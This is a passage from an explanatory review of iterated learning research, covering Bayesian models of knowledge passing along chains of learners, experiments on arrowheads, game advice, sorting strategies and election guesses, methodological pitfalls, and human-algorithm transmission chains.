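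Beppu and Griffiths also ran the comparison with people, who had to learn how one quantity depends on another. According to *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014), groups that passed on examples did no better than single learners with data from the world, while groups that passed on their whole theory eventually learned the correct relation.

Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, objects to the claim that knowledge can accumulate only when people communicate about beliefs. If that were always true, Bryson argues, nobody could explain how people became able to communicate beliefs. Bryson also points out that in Kirby's simulations of language, structure accumulated among learners who had no beliefs or intentions to share. This is a good argument against treating the claim as a universal rule, but the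 simulated languages became easier to learn, which isn't the same as getting closer to a fact about the world.

### Words that fit the world

Even if learners' own evidence doesn't accumulate, it can change where a chain ends. Perfors and Navarro (2014), in *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world*, applied this idea to language. Griffiths and Kalish had assumed that a language implies nothing about which things people will meet. Perfors and Navarro dropped that assumption. Words for "small" and "large", for instance, suit a world where objects come in two sizes, and learners may favour such a language once they have looked around. The chain then settles at approximately

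π(h) = Σₓ P(h | x) Q(x),

where x is a sample of things in the world, Q(x) is the probability of meeting that sample, and P(h | x) is the probability a learner gives language h after seeing the things but hearing no words. Suppose learners give a size-based language a prior of 0.3 and a colour-based one 0.7, but the objects themselves favour the size-based language by four to one. It should then turn up 63 per cent of the time.

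In an experiment that Perfors and Navarro first reported in 2011, participants learned words for half of 36 squares, then typed words for all of them. The squares came in six sizes and six shades from black to white. In one version there was a wide gap between the three smaller sizes and the three larger ones, in another there was a gap between the dark and light shades, and in the third the squares varied evenly. Each version had two chains of 20 people. The researchers scored how well the final words matched a division by size or by shade, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance:

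| Squares | Match with size | Match with shade |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between sizes | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Gap between shades | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| No gap | −0.02 | 0.06 |

The difference is large and consistent, though it comes from only six chains. It is less clear that the mathematics describes its cause. People may have confused squares that looked alike, which would also produce one word for each cluster, even if nobody considered which language suits which world.

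### How much has to get through

People rarely give a full account of their beliefs, but they often pass on more than a few examples. Whalen and colleagues tested an intermediate case with 927 people in 45 chains. Participants decided which of eight blocks were "blickets". They watched a machine test two, four or six of the blocks, five times each. The machine lit up 90 per cent of the time for a blicket and 10 per cent for any other block. Participants also saw the previous person's verdict on all eight blocks.

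With two blocks tested per person, the second to sixth generations made fewer errors than the first, whether the category was simple or complicated. But in most versions the improvement was limited, as the researchers' model had predicted, even though the machine tested 60 blocks in each chain. One likely reason is that newcomers couldn't tell which of the previous person's verdicts came from watching the machine test a block and which were guesses, so some of the evidence was lost at every step.

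Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, calculated how such losses affect accuracy over generations. Their simulated learners estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, whose true values are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first learner starts with a count of 1 for each outcome. Each learner observes one outcome, adds 1 to that outcome's count and sends all three counts to the next learner. With perfect communication, the counts build up and the estimate keeps improving. The researchers then limited how many bits a message could carry, so the next learner might receive only an approximation. It would take about 13 bits to send any combination of three counts up to 20 without error.

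Learners who received more than about 10 bits of information from the previous generation did almost as well over 20 generations as learners with perfect communication. With roughly 7.5 to 10 bits, many chains improved for a while and then levelled off, because some of the intermediate beliefs needed to reach the truth were almost never passed on accurately. With less than about 6 bits, learners did worse than someone with one observation and no teacher. Even when these learners received no information, they usually started with counts of 4, 4 and 4, as if they had already seen nine evenly divided outcomes, and one observation does little to change that.

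The exact thresholds depend on the task. Low communication rates do harm because the simulated learners trust whatever they receive, and Prystawski and colleagues expect that real animals would rely on their own learning if communication were that poor. The steepness of the curve matters more to their argument because, in the middle range, a fraction of a bit can determine whether knowledge keeps accumulating. A small advantage in communication might therefore explain a large difference between human culture and that of other species.

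They also prove a limit on what any such chain can achieve. If there are N equally likely possibilities, the probability that the chain fails to identify the right one is at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ N.

Here I is the smaller of two totals, both in bits: the information that learners pass to each other over the whole chain, and the information about the truth in the first learner's prior and everyone's observations. Better communication therefore can't make up for uninformative observations. With 1,024 possibilities and an I of 4, the chain must fail at least half the time.

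### Popularity as a prior

A population can also pass on a probability without anyone stating it. Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, describe a strategy they call social sampling. A newcomer picks a random member of the previous generation and considers that person's belief. The better the belief fits the newcomer's own evidence, the more likely the newcomer is to accept it. Otherwise the newcomer picks someone else. If a share s of the previous generation believes a claim, the share in the next generation is

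s L₁ / (s L₁ + (1 − s) L₀),

where L₁ is the likelihood of the newcomers' evidence if the claim is true and L₀ its likelihood if the claim is false. This is Bayes' rule with the claim's popularity as the prior.

In the first experiment, participants classified gems using laboratory tests. A test was positive 60 per cent of the time if a gem belonged to a class and 30 per cent of the time if it didn't. Suppose half of one generation thinks a gem belongs to the class, and the next generation sees three positive results out of four. Under social sampling, the share of believers rises to 82 per cent. If the generation after that sees two positives out of four, the share rises to 86 per cent, although those four results alone would justify only 57 per cent. One person who had seen all eight results would also be 86 per cent sure. The share of believers matches that person's confidence exactly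 only in an infinitely large population, where chance doesn't affect the share.

Social samplers have no bias of their own to add. They start from what the previous generation believed, as learners do when they receive a teacher's posterior. Participants in the dots experiment, by contrast, became more accurate but also more biased.

The gem experiment had 600 people in three networks, each with ten generations of 20. The popularity of a classification correlated at 0.88 with the latest test results and at 0.60 with all the results so far. Some of the second correlation arises because the total includes the latest results, but the total still helped to predict popularity after Hardy and colleagues allowed for this. People accumulated evidence, though much less than they could have. They looked up extra earlier classifications on only 19 per cent of trials, and otherwise saw just the one they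 were given.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people designed spaceships after seeing one earlier design and which of its parts had failed. The correlation between their designs and all the evidence so far ranged from 0.16, in generations of five who saw one flight each, to 0.65, in generations of 20 who saw four flights with more reliable evidence. In that condition, however, a model in which people simply copy others fitted better than social sampling did.

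### Searching for a better arrowhead

People who want a better tool also have to search for it, and their expectations can hold back the search. In *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, Thompson and Griffiths (2021) asked participants to design arrowheads for a virtual hunt. Each participant saw the previous person's arrowhead for three seconds and rebuilt it from memory, using sliders for its width and length. They then tested four variations within 30 pixels of the rebuilt arrowhead, saw how each scored, and submitted a design for the next person to inherit. Scores fell smoothly with distance from a single best design worth 1,000 points, so moving closer to it always raised the score.

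The best arrowhead design differed between four environments, each with 25 chains of ten people. To find out what people expected, the researchers ran another 25 chains in which participants only rebuilt arrowheads from memory. The average arrowhead in these chains was 103 pixels wide and 108 long.

| Environment | Distance of best design from expected width (pixels) | Distance from expected length (pixels) | Average score |
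|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 33 | 856 |
| 2 | 12 | 33 | 883 |
| 3 | 28 | 8 | 934 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 950 |

People scored higher where the best design was closer to what they expected, although scores in the first two environments did not differ significantly. Scores stopped rising after the third generation, so longer chains would probably not have closed the gap.

In Thompson and Griffiths's model, testing moves a design some fraction k of the way towards the best one in each generation, and memory moves it a fraction m of the way towards the expected one. The chain settles where the two movements balance, at

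expected + [k / (k + m)] × (best − expected).

If k is 0.1, m is 0.2 and the best width is 30 pixels from the expected width, the chain settles 10 pixels from the expected width. There, testing moves the design 2 pixels toward the best width and memory moves it 2 pixels back.

The actual arrowheads ended up about a third of the way from the expected design to the best one, in both width and length. Thompson and Griffiths report that their formula accounts for 97 per cent of the variance, but one of its two predictors is the expected size, which was the same for everyone. The figure is therefore high mostly because arrowheads were around 100 pixels across rather than zero.

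The expected arrowhead was also close to the middle of both sliders, so part of the bias may be a habit of leaving sliders near the centre. The bias held people back only because they had to rebuild the arrowhead from memory. With perfect copying, m is zero and the chain reaches the best design, as simulated searchers without a bias also did in all four environments. A toolmaker who can look at the old arrowhead while making a new one should therefore lose much less.

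### Written advice

Writing is another way to protect knowledge from faulty memory. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, had ten chains of eight people play ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game. The instructions covered little more than the controls. In one game, players had to pick up a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. Before each game, players read a message from the previous player, and afterwards they could edit it for the next one. Their pay depended on their own performance and the next player's.

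The first players won almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation won about 1.5 more than the one before. With each generation, players also needed about four fewer key presses to win a level. The typical message grew from two sentences to six, and the most successful players made the most changes.

Results still varied a lot from one player to the next, and sometimes a player failed the first level of a game that the previous player had completed. These chains often recovered at once, because the message box already contained the inherited advice and weak players tended to leave it unchanged. A player who did badly could therefore still pass on good advice, unlike a toolmaker whose mistakes are passed on in the arrowhead itself.

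### Choosing whom to copy

Good advice helps less when the best strategy is hard to learn. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, gave 3,450 people a sorting problem. They had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, and the two swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Fewer comparisons earned a higher score.

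Most people with a recognisable strategy used one of two methods that computer scientists already knew:

- **Selection sort** compares the first position with each of the other five, then the second with each of the four after it, and so on. It always takes 15 comparisons and always works.
- **Gnome sort** compares neighbours. Whenever two images swap, the person follows the moved image back until it stops swapping, then returns to where they left off. If the images happen to be in order already, this takes five comparisons. For a random order it takes about 11 on average.

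Gnome sort is harder to describe and learn because each comparison depends on the result of the previous one. In the first generation, where everyone worked alone, 16 per cent of people used selection sort and 13 per cent used gnome sort.

The experiment had 20 populations, each with 12 generations of 15 people. From the second generation on, people saw a sample of eight members of the previous generation and chose up to three to learn from. In ten of the populations, they could also see how well those eight had scored. By the last four generations, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations where people couldn't see scores, and gnome sort dominated eight of the ten where they could. Average performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.33 in the first generation to 0.43 in the last four without visible scores and 0.51 with them.

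A rough calculation shows why seeing the scores made such a difference. Only about 35 per cent of people who learned from a high performer became high performers themselves. Suppose a generation of 15 has two high performers. If people choose three teachers blindly, 37 per cent will learn from at least one of the two, and 35 per cent of those will become high performers. The next generation will then have about two again, few enough to disappear by chance. If people can see the scores, 80 per cent will find a high performer in their sample of eight, and the next generation will have about four. A strategy that most learners fail to pick up can therefore still spread if its users attract enough learners.

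### Evidence, language and teachers

These experiments provide better evidence for the value of choosing a teacher than for the value of language. Thompson and colleagues assigned people at random to see the scores or not, so seeing the scores must have caused the difference between the groups. *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms* (2025) reports a similar benefit for melodies, which became more complex and more pleasant when the researchers added selection and more elaborate networks to a simple chain. Because both changes mattered, this result is weaker evidence for the effect of selection alone.

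Tessler and colleagues tested only chains that passed on text, so their experiment shows that written advice can be enough for progress, but not that progress requires it. In the sorting task, people left both a written description and a demonstration of their strategy. In a follow-up experiment, the demonstrations did more to pass on complex strategies, although the descriptions helped too. This is compatible with Beppu and Griffiths's finding that participants gained nothing from examples, because someone who watches another person sort images sees every step and its result, whereas a pair of numbers shows neither the teacher's rule nor how sure the teacher is of it.

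Learners' own evidence helps too. In all four environments, people who could test their arrowheads produced better ones than people who only rebuilt them from memory. But in Beppu and Griffiths's experiment, people who had their own evidence but passed on only examples made no lasting progress, so the benefit also depends on what people pass on.

It is harder to say whether a chain achieves more than one person could with enough time. Tessler and colleagues compared their chains with people who played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, both reached the same level after roughly the same number of lives. The lone players had an advantage, because they continued from the level they had reached, while each new member of a chain started from the beginning. In the sorting task, some people practised alone for 52 trials, the total for four generations. They did better than people in the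 populations without scores but worse than people who could choose their teachers by score. But a whole population completes far more than 52 trials, and a person who practised for longer might have caught up.

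## When does a chain fail to show what its members expect?

The arrowhead makers could discover that they were wrong because each design earned a score. A chain that measures expectations gives no scores, so researchers have to rely on the theorem's assumptions to interpret where it ends. A chain can move away from the prior if learners maximise or have evidence of their own. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning*, outcomes reflect learners' biases, but a stronger result holds only in some restricted cases. Those cases also require learners to share a prior, learn from one teacher each and understand how their evidence arose.

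### A stubborn minority

Suppose one person in ten believes A whatever signal they receive. Everyone else gives A and B equal prior probability and samples a belief from the posterior. Signals match the sender's belief 95 per cent of the time, and everyone knows this. The average prior for A is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55.

An ordinary learner adopts A with probability 0.905 if the previous person held A, and 0.095 if the previous person held B. If people join the chain in random order, the settled probability of A, x, satisfies

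x = 0.1 + 0.9 × [0.905x + 0.095(1 − x)],

which gives 0.68. If signals match beliefs only 60 per cent of the time, the two probabilities become 0.52 and 0.48, and the chain settles at 0.55, the average prior.

Faithful transmission helps the minority because stubborn believers influence ordinary learners but are never swayed by them, however clear the signals. When signals are right 95 per cent of the time, the first ordinary learner after a stubborn believer adopts A 91 per cent of the time, the second 83 per cent and the third 77 per cent. When signals are right 60 per cent of the time, the figures are 52 per cent for the first learner and almost exactly 50 per cent for the second. If signals were always right, the chain would stay at A for good once the first stubborn believer had joined.

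A chain like this can even show a bias in the wrong direction. Suppose nine learners in ten lean towards B, giving A a prior of 0.4, and the tenth is certain of A. The average prior for A is 0.46, which still favours B. But if signals are 95 per cent accurate, the chain is at A 62 per cent of the time.

In all these cases, the chain settles at a weighted average of its members' priors. Each person's weight is how much they rely on their own prior rather than on the previous person. A stubborn believer has a weight of 1. An ordinary learner with an even prior has a weight of 1 − (0.905 − 0.095), or 0.19, when signals are good, and 0.96 when they are poor.

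### Four simulations

*When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) uses four simulations to explore chains that mix learners with different expectations. In the first, each learner heard ten sentences and produced ten. Half the learners expected 67 per cent of sentences to follow a certain grammatical rule, but changed their minds easily because their prior counted for only as much as three sentences. The other half expected 9 per cent, and their prior counted for as much as 11 sentences. Chains with only one kind of learner settled at that kind's expectation. Mixed chains settled at 27 per cent, below the average expectation of 38 per cent. In those chains, the easily persuaded learners followed the rule 36 per cent of the time, far below their own expectation, while the others' rate rose only from 9 to 17.5 per cent.

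The figure is 27 per cent because the easily persuaded learners give their prior a weight of 3/13 in their answers, while the others give theirs a weight of 11/21.

A much smaller group can have a large effect. When 5 per cent of learners were almost certain of the rule and the rest had no preference, the chain followed the rule nearly 80 per cent of the time, although the learners' average expectation was about 52 per cent. The weights reproduce the result of nearly 80 per cent if each lesson has 100 sentences. With ten sentences per lesson, the same mixture would settle at about 61 per cent.

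In the second simulation, twelve jurors pass round a notepad and each writes down which side they favour. The pages are so thin that each juror can read the previous vote. Half the jurors are "goats", who ignore that vote and favour the plaintiff with probability 0.4. The other half are "sheep", who start at 0.6 but treat the previous vote as 90 per cent reliable. In the long run, goats alone vote for the plaintiff 40 per cent of the time and sheep alone 67 per cent. An even mixture does so 45 per cent of the time, much closer to the goats' rate. Navarro and colleagues give 43 per cent for the mixture, which fits a reliability of 0.95, the figure in a conference version of *When extremists win*.

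The third simulation used a standard model of categorisation that wasn't designed to be Bayesian. Learners sorted eight items along a line into two categories by comparing each new item with labelled examples. Some compared it only with its closest neighbours, while others gave distant examples almost as much influence. On their own, learners of the first kind produced tidy categories, each covering an unbroken stretch of the line, and learners of the second kind produced categories of very unequal size. In mixed chains, the average tidiness of the categories hardly changed, but all the learners now produced categories that were unequal in size to almost the same degree. Navarro and colleagues say they did not expect mixing to distort one bias so much more than the other.

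The last simulation was the most general. Learners estimated a number, and the researchers varied what they expected, how firmly, and how much they passed on. In the standard case, half the learners expected 0 and the other half expected 1 with three times the precision. Calculated from the weights, the average belief is 0.64 if each learner passes on one judgement, 0.75 with three and 0.84 with ten. Passing on more judgements, which widens the transmission bottleneck, therefore gives the more confident group more influence. When all learners share a prior, the size of the bottleneck affects only how soon a chain of samplers settles.

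When every learner had a different expectation, the average belief usually stayed the same. It moved noticeably in only one of six versions, where extreme learners were the most confident and most of the extreme views lay on the same side. In the other five, strong influences either cancelled out or were absent. *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule* (Ferdinand and Zuidema, 2009) also mixed learners with different biases but showed no systematic distortion. Navarro and colleagues suggest this was because its learners held their biases equally strongly. Even when the average stayed the same, beliefs within a chain were always less varied than the learners' own expectations.

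### Advice from a friend in a bar

To test the idea on people, Navarro and colleagues asked them, before Australia's 2016 election, who would become prime minister after it. The options were Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, who led the two main parties, and John Howard and Gordon Brown, retired prime ministers of Australia and Britain. The researchers expected Australians, but not Americans, to know that Howard and Brown were not candidates.

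First, 42 students in Sydney and 38 online workers in the United States divided 100 per cent among the four names. The Australians gave Turnbull 47 per cent and Shorten 35 per cent on average. The Americans spread their guesses almost evenly, from 21 per cent for Shorten to 29 per cent for Howard.

Another 320 people, 196 of them American, imagined that a friend in a bar had recommended one of the names, which the researchers had picked at random. The friend followed Australian politics closely but had had several drinks, so participants had reasons both to trust the advice and to reject it. Sixty per cent of the Americans followed it. The Australians tended to choose Turnbull whatever the friend said, naming him in 58 per cent of their answers.

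The researchers built chains from these answers afterwards. If one person had answered "Turnbull", the computer picked the next person at random from those whose friend had recommended Turnbull. People had responded only to the advice in front of them, so this should produce the same results as actually passing answers from person to person.

Turnbull became the most common answer when as few as 10 to 20 per cent of a chain's members were Australian. In all-American chains, participants chose Turnbull 30 per cent of the time and Brown 42 per cent. In chains that were 90 per cent Australian, the Americans chose Turnbull 47 per cent of the time and Brown 24 per cent. The Australians' answers changed much less when Americans joined. An experimenter who saw only the mixed chains would conclude that Americans knew a lot about Australian politics.

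### How much is left of the method

Navarro and colleagues conclude that these effects make iterated learning "untenable as a methodological tool when large individual differences exist". Their simulations support this for chains that pass between people. The 62 per cent example shows that such a chain may not even reveal which hypothesis most people favour. An experimenter also cannot check for individual differences by looking at how similar the answers in a chain are, because the chain itself makes them similar.

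The experiment is weaker evidence than the simulations. The chain made up only of Americans ended at 42 per cent for Brown, although Americans who reported their expectations directly had given him only 23 per cent, so Australians can't have caused that gap. The Americans may have differed among themselves, and only about 49 of them saw each piece of advice. They also believed that the advice came from someone who knew the subject, whereas in the simulated chain it came from another American. Shared priors were therefore not the only assumption that failed. The researchers also deliberately chose groups that differed in both knowledge and confidence, and most tasks with bars or fish probably don't divide people so sharply.

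Within-person chains avoid the problem of mixing because each chain contains only one person's prior, so the experimenter can see how much people differ. Yan and colleagues used such chains to study emotions in faces and found considerable differences between people. This supports Navarro's warning about averaging people in a single chain, but it also shows that researchers can measure the differences. Their method took 1,000 trials per person. That is feasible for quick choices between two faces, but hardly for learning a language of 27 words, where people would also remember what they had typed before.

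Navarro and colleagues mention, without taking a position, that a researcher could also fit a psychological model to each pair of lesson and answer instead of relying on the end of the chain. The model could include differences in confidence, but it would need several answers from each person, because somebody who sees one *a* and answers A might already have been sure of A or might just be following the lesson.

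The objection is much weaker when the chain is a model of cultural change. Real populations also contain stubborn people, and if a confident minority shapes a language, a chain that includes one is more realistic than a chain without it.

### More than one teacher

Griffiths and Kalish showed that a very large population settles where a single chain does, provided everyone learns from one randomly chosen person. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, let each sentence in a lesson come from a different person. There were two languages, speakers used the wrong one in 5 per cent of sentences, and learners sampled. The table shows the percentage of the population that ended up with the language favoured by the prior, after an even start:

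| Prior of the favoured language (per cent) | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 3 sentences | 5 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51 | 55 | 98 | 99.7 |
| 60 | 60 | 82 | 98 | 99.8 |
| 90 | 90 | 98 | 99 | 99.9 |

With a single teacher, the result would equal the prior no matter how many sentences the learner heard, but researchers can infer almost nothing about the prior's strength from the result when there are three or more teachers.

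This happens because learners still assume they are hearing one language. Suppose someone hears two sentences in one language and one in the other. Under that assumption, the odd sentence must be a mistake, and the evidence supports the majority language by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. If the favoured language has a prior of 60 per cent, a learner adopts it 97 per cent of the time when it has the majority of the three sentences, and adopts the other language 93 per cent of the time when the other has the majority. Majorities therefore grow, so if 60 per cent of one generation speak the favoured language, 64 per cent of the next will, and 69 per cent of the one after that.

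The initial mix of languages also has a lasting effect. With a prior of 60 per cent and three sentences per lesson, the favoured language wins only if at least about 45 per cent of the population speak it at the start. Otherwise, the other language takes over. In a larger model with 27 languages, Smith found that some languages with a high or middling prior ended up rarer than languages with the lowest prior, so nobody could work out even the order of the learners' preferences from how common each language was.

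In the experiment on "fip" and "tay", by contrast, a second teacher slowed change. Learners could reproduce a mixture of the two plural markers, so chance variations in the two teachers' usage partly cancelled out. Smith's learners had to settle on one language, which turned a small majority into a large one.

In *Iterated Learning of Multiple Languages from Multiple Teachers*, Burkett and Griffiths (2010) let learners acquire several languages. When learners expected strongly enough that the people around them spoke different languages, the prior regained the influence it has in a simple chain. The number of teachers therefore matters less than whether learners allow for teachers who speak different languages.

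*Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* (2015) reports that continuous features of speech, such as vowel sounds, change in an abrupt transition when learners have two or more teachers. Whalen and Griffiths extended iterated learning models to structured populations in *Adding population structure to models of language evolution by iterated learning* (2017). An experimenter who wants to measure a prior can give each participant one teacher, but then has to be careful about applying the result to a community.

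### Mistaken ideas about the evidence

Chains can also go wrong when everyone shares a prior and has one teacher, as a jury made up entirely of sheep demonstrates. Each juror starts with a probability of 0.6 for the plaintiff. After a vote for the defendant, the next juror votes for the plaintiff with probability

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.14.

After a vote for the plaintiff, the next juror votes for the defendant with probability 0.07. The chain settles at two votes in three for the plaintiff, and nearly reaches that proportion by the twelfth juror.

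The sheep treat each vote as new evidence, although every juror heard the same trial. They therefore count the trial twice, much as participants in the model of the dots experiment counted their bias twice. The effect of this error is limited, because even near-total trust in the previous vote can at most square the prior odds. In the long run, a prior of 0.6 can become 0.69, and one of 0.9 can become 0.99.

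The theorem does not cover these jurors because they allow for errors that nobody makes. If one juror in ten really had written down the wrong side by accident, their beliefs would have settled at exactly 0.6. Learners who underestimate the errors in what they see move the chain in the opposite direction. This is why a prior of 0.7 became 0.59 in the earlier two-hypothesis example.

Instructions may change what participants think about their evidence. In *An experiment in iterated function learning*, Ferdinand and Zuidema repeated the bar experiment from Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky's *Iterated learning*, starting every chain from random pairs. They ran eight chains with ordinary instructions, and five reached a rising line. In seven more, they told participants that some training pairs were random. People who trust their training less should rely more on their expectations, so these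 chains should have settled sooner. Three reached a rising line and one a falling line. These four took two generations on average, compared with 2.4 under the ordinary instructions.

The comparison had too few chains to settle the question, but one participant's comments illustrate the expected effect. After trying many rules without success, the participant remembered the warning about noise and went back to their first idea, that the bars were inversely related.

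The same study included one chain of nine graduate students in logic and cognitive science. The researchers told them they would be learning a function. The students worked hard to find the right rule and passed on complicated rules quite faithfully. For example, the first student hesitated between making the second bar twice as long as the first and making it half as long, and the next two students inferred that both rules applied. After nine generations, the chain showed no sign of reaching a rising line. The students might have had different expectations from other people, or they might have had better memories and more patience. One chain isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it suggests that whether a chain reaches a rising line depends on who takes part and what they think the task is.

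The best protection is a task like the one with amoebae, in which the experimenter controls the process that produces the examples and participants can understand that process. Otherwise, the experimenter can at least ask participants afterwards where they thought the examples came from.

### What people remember and what they guess

A chain may also drift towards material that is easier to remember, even if nobody expects that material to be more common. Suppose people must remember one of two patterns, X or Y. They forget X 10 per cent of the time and Y 40 per cent of the time, and when they forget, they guess X or Y with equal probability. X then turns into Y in 5 per cent of reproductions, and Y turns into X in 20 per cent. In the long run, X makes up four fifths of the reproductions, although people don't favour it when they guess.

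An ideal Bayesian would treat having forgotten the pattern as evidence that it was Y, because people forget Y four times as often as the other pattern. Someone with an even prior should therefore guess Y 80 per cent of the time, rather than half the time. Each pattern would then turn into the other in 8 per cent of reproductions, and the chain would settle at one half, as the theorem requires. The first chain fails to reveal the prior because people overlook how their own memory works. The crowding of remembered dots near the corners of shapes raised a similar difficulty.

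Studying a single generation helps to separate the two causes, because easily remembered material has not had time to displace the rest. Badham and colleagues showed people grids of 16 squares, eight black and eight white, for 1.5 seconds, then had them reproduce each grid either immediately or after 15 seconds of arithmetic. In the second experiment, the 36 participants correctly reproduced 92 per cent of the squares in random patterns when they responded immediately and 70 per cent after the delay.

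The researchers then compared each reproduction with other people's reproductions of different patterns, and with the originals of those patterns. The two comparisons differed only in the errors that the other people had made. The reproductions shared errors, so people were distorting patterns in similar ways from the first generation. This is evidence of a common tendency at recall, though that tendency could come from a habit of filling in squares as much as from an expectation about patterns.

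Badham and colleagues also tested whether one person's mistaken version is easier for the next person to remember. In the first experiment, it was easier when they averaged the results by pattern, but not when they averaged by participant. The second experiment, which had more usable data, showed no reliable advantage either way. One round of errors may be too little to make a pattern noticeably easier. Longer chains do produce material that is easier to learn, but both causes can contribute at once.

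Guessing can also create a false impression. Some of Ferdinand and Zuidema's participants had no idea how the bars were related, and said afterwards that they had either answered at random or made the second bar as long as the first. Matching the lengths produces a perfect rising line, but the line only shows what people do when they don't know the answer. Researchers who want to predict answers may be content to call that a bias, but those who want to know what people believe about the world should not. They need evidence from outside the chain, such as participants' confidence in each answer.

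### Has the chain settled?

Even if every assumption holds, the end of a chain reflects the prior only if the seed no longer affects the answers. The usual test is to start several groups of chains from very different seeds and compare their answers at each generation. If the groups still differ, the chains have not settled. Yeung and Griffiths found this way that their estimates of background causes still depended on the starting values. The seeds should lie on opposite sides of the expected result, since chains that start close together may agree from the beginning.

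Finding no detectable difference between chains started from different seeds means little unless there are many chains. Suppose each chain ends at either A or B, and about 70 per cent end at A. The margin of error on the difference between two seeds is about 40 percentage points with ten chains per seed, and still about 13 with 100. Experimenters should therefore report how large a difference their data can't rule out, as well as the test result.

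A chain that has stopped changing may not have settled either. In the earlier example with two hypotheses and ten signals per lesson, successive learners in a settled chain hold the same hypothesis about 98 per cent of the time, so a chain of ten people will usually look stable wherever it began. Ferdinand and Zuidema stopped some of their chains once at least two generations had produced a rising line, to save participants for new chains. Rules like this prevent researchers from seeing any later change away from the expected answer.

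How many generations a chain needs depends on how much there is to learn. According to an abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, if a language is defined by *n* yes-or-no choices, or by the ranking of *n* constraints, the number of generations that Bayesian learners need grows at most in proportion to *n* log *n*. By that measure, a language with 100 choices could need about 20 times as many generations as one with ten.

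Instead of running long chains, researchers can collect answers to every possible lesson and calculate where a chain would end, as Ferdinand and colleagues did for words and marbles. Navarro and colleagues simulated their election chains for 100,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000, which removes the influence of the seed. Uncertainty about how people would answer remains, because every step reused answers from the same 320 participants. If a rare answer happens to be missing from the data, the calculated endpoint can be badly wrong.

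### Counting answers that depend on each other

Answers within a chain are not independent observations, because each person has learned from the one before. The jury of sheep is an extreme case. Under the model, 27 per cent of such juries vote unanimously for the plaintiff, compared with only 0.2 per cent if the jurors voted independently with the same prior. Once the chain has settled, twelve votes from sheep provide about as much information about the average vote as two independent votes.

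For a settled chain with two hypotheses, a simple formula gives the approximate number of independent answers that N generations are worth:

N × (1 − f) / (1 + f),

where f is the fraction of the distance from the settled value that remains after each generation. In the example with a prior of 0.7, f was 0.32 with one signal per lesson, 0.51 with two and about 0.95 with ten. A hundred generations are therefore worth about 52, 32 and three independent answers. A researcher who treats them as a hundred will be far too confident, especially in the last case. The simplest remedy is to take one value from each chain, such as its final answer or the average of its last few, and treat the chains as the sample.

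An experimenter with 100 participants has to choose between more chains and longer ones. With two signals per lesson, 20 chains of five people are better than ten chains of ten. Even if all 20 start at B, after five generations they are on average only about two percentage points from where they will settle, and 20 final answers give a more precise estimate than ten. With ten signals per lesson, no arrangement works well. Chains of ten people still largely reflect their seed, while a single chain of 100 loses nearly all trace of it but provides very little independent evidence.

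Shortening the lessons is the obvious solution, and among people who sample it also reduces the influence of a stubborn minority. If people maximise, however, it may change where the chain ends.

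## What changes when some of the learners are machines?

Experimenters have to infer the biases of human participants, but they can choose a computer program's bias and where it enters the chain. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues used such a program to test whether people keep a good solution that goes against their own habits.

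### An algorithm in second place

Each participant saw a network of six nodes with arrows between them. Following an arrow won 20 or 140 points, or lost 20 or 100. Participants watched the previous player's eight moves, saw the score, and had 15 seconds to enter eight moves of their own on the same network. In tasks like this, people tend to stop exploring a route once they meet a large loss, even if bigger gains lie beyond it. The algorithm had the opposite tendency. The researchers tuned it to score about as well as a person, and it copied the previous player's moves whenever its own would have scored lower.

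The experiment had 177 participants and 800 networks, with two chains of eight players for each network. One chain consisted only of people, and in the other the second player was the algorithm. Participants did not know which players were human. On networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the people who came straight after the algorithm scored 31 points more than they otherwise would have (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 46). The people after them scored 13 points more (−2 to 29), and the experiment detected no benefit from the fifth generation on. If the advantage kept shrinking at the same rate, it would average about two points over the last four generations, which is too small for this experiment to detect.

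The algorithm's contribution faded much as a seed does, even though everyone could see how well it had scored. One reason is that people copied about 17 per cent fewer moves from the algorithm than from a person with the same score. People in the all-human chains also copied less from solutions with more large losses, so the losses themselves probably put them off. In the researchers' simulations, a single algorithm near the start never had a lasting effect, but algorithms at random positions throughout the chain could keep scores higher.

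### A discovery that people kept

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues gave a machine's solution a better chance of surviving. Players now made ten moves, and they could reach the best arrows, worth 400 points each, only after taking at least three losses of 50 points. A player who always took the largest immediate gain could score at most 2,000, while one who accepted the early losses could reach 2,650. A program discovered this strategy after about five minutes of training.

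The 1,155 participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, programs took three of the eight places in the first generation. Everyone in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player solve four networks, repeated the moves, and tried each network themselves. They then solved four new networks for the next generation to watch.

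In the populations without programs, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with programs, 90 per cent of the first learners chose a program as their teacher. People in nine of these 15 populations still used the strategy in the last generation, while the other six populations had lost it. In each generation, 30 to 50 per cent of participants described the strategy in writing, although nobody passed these descriptions on. People had therefore understood the idea well enough to use it on networks they had never seen.

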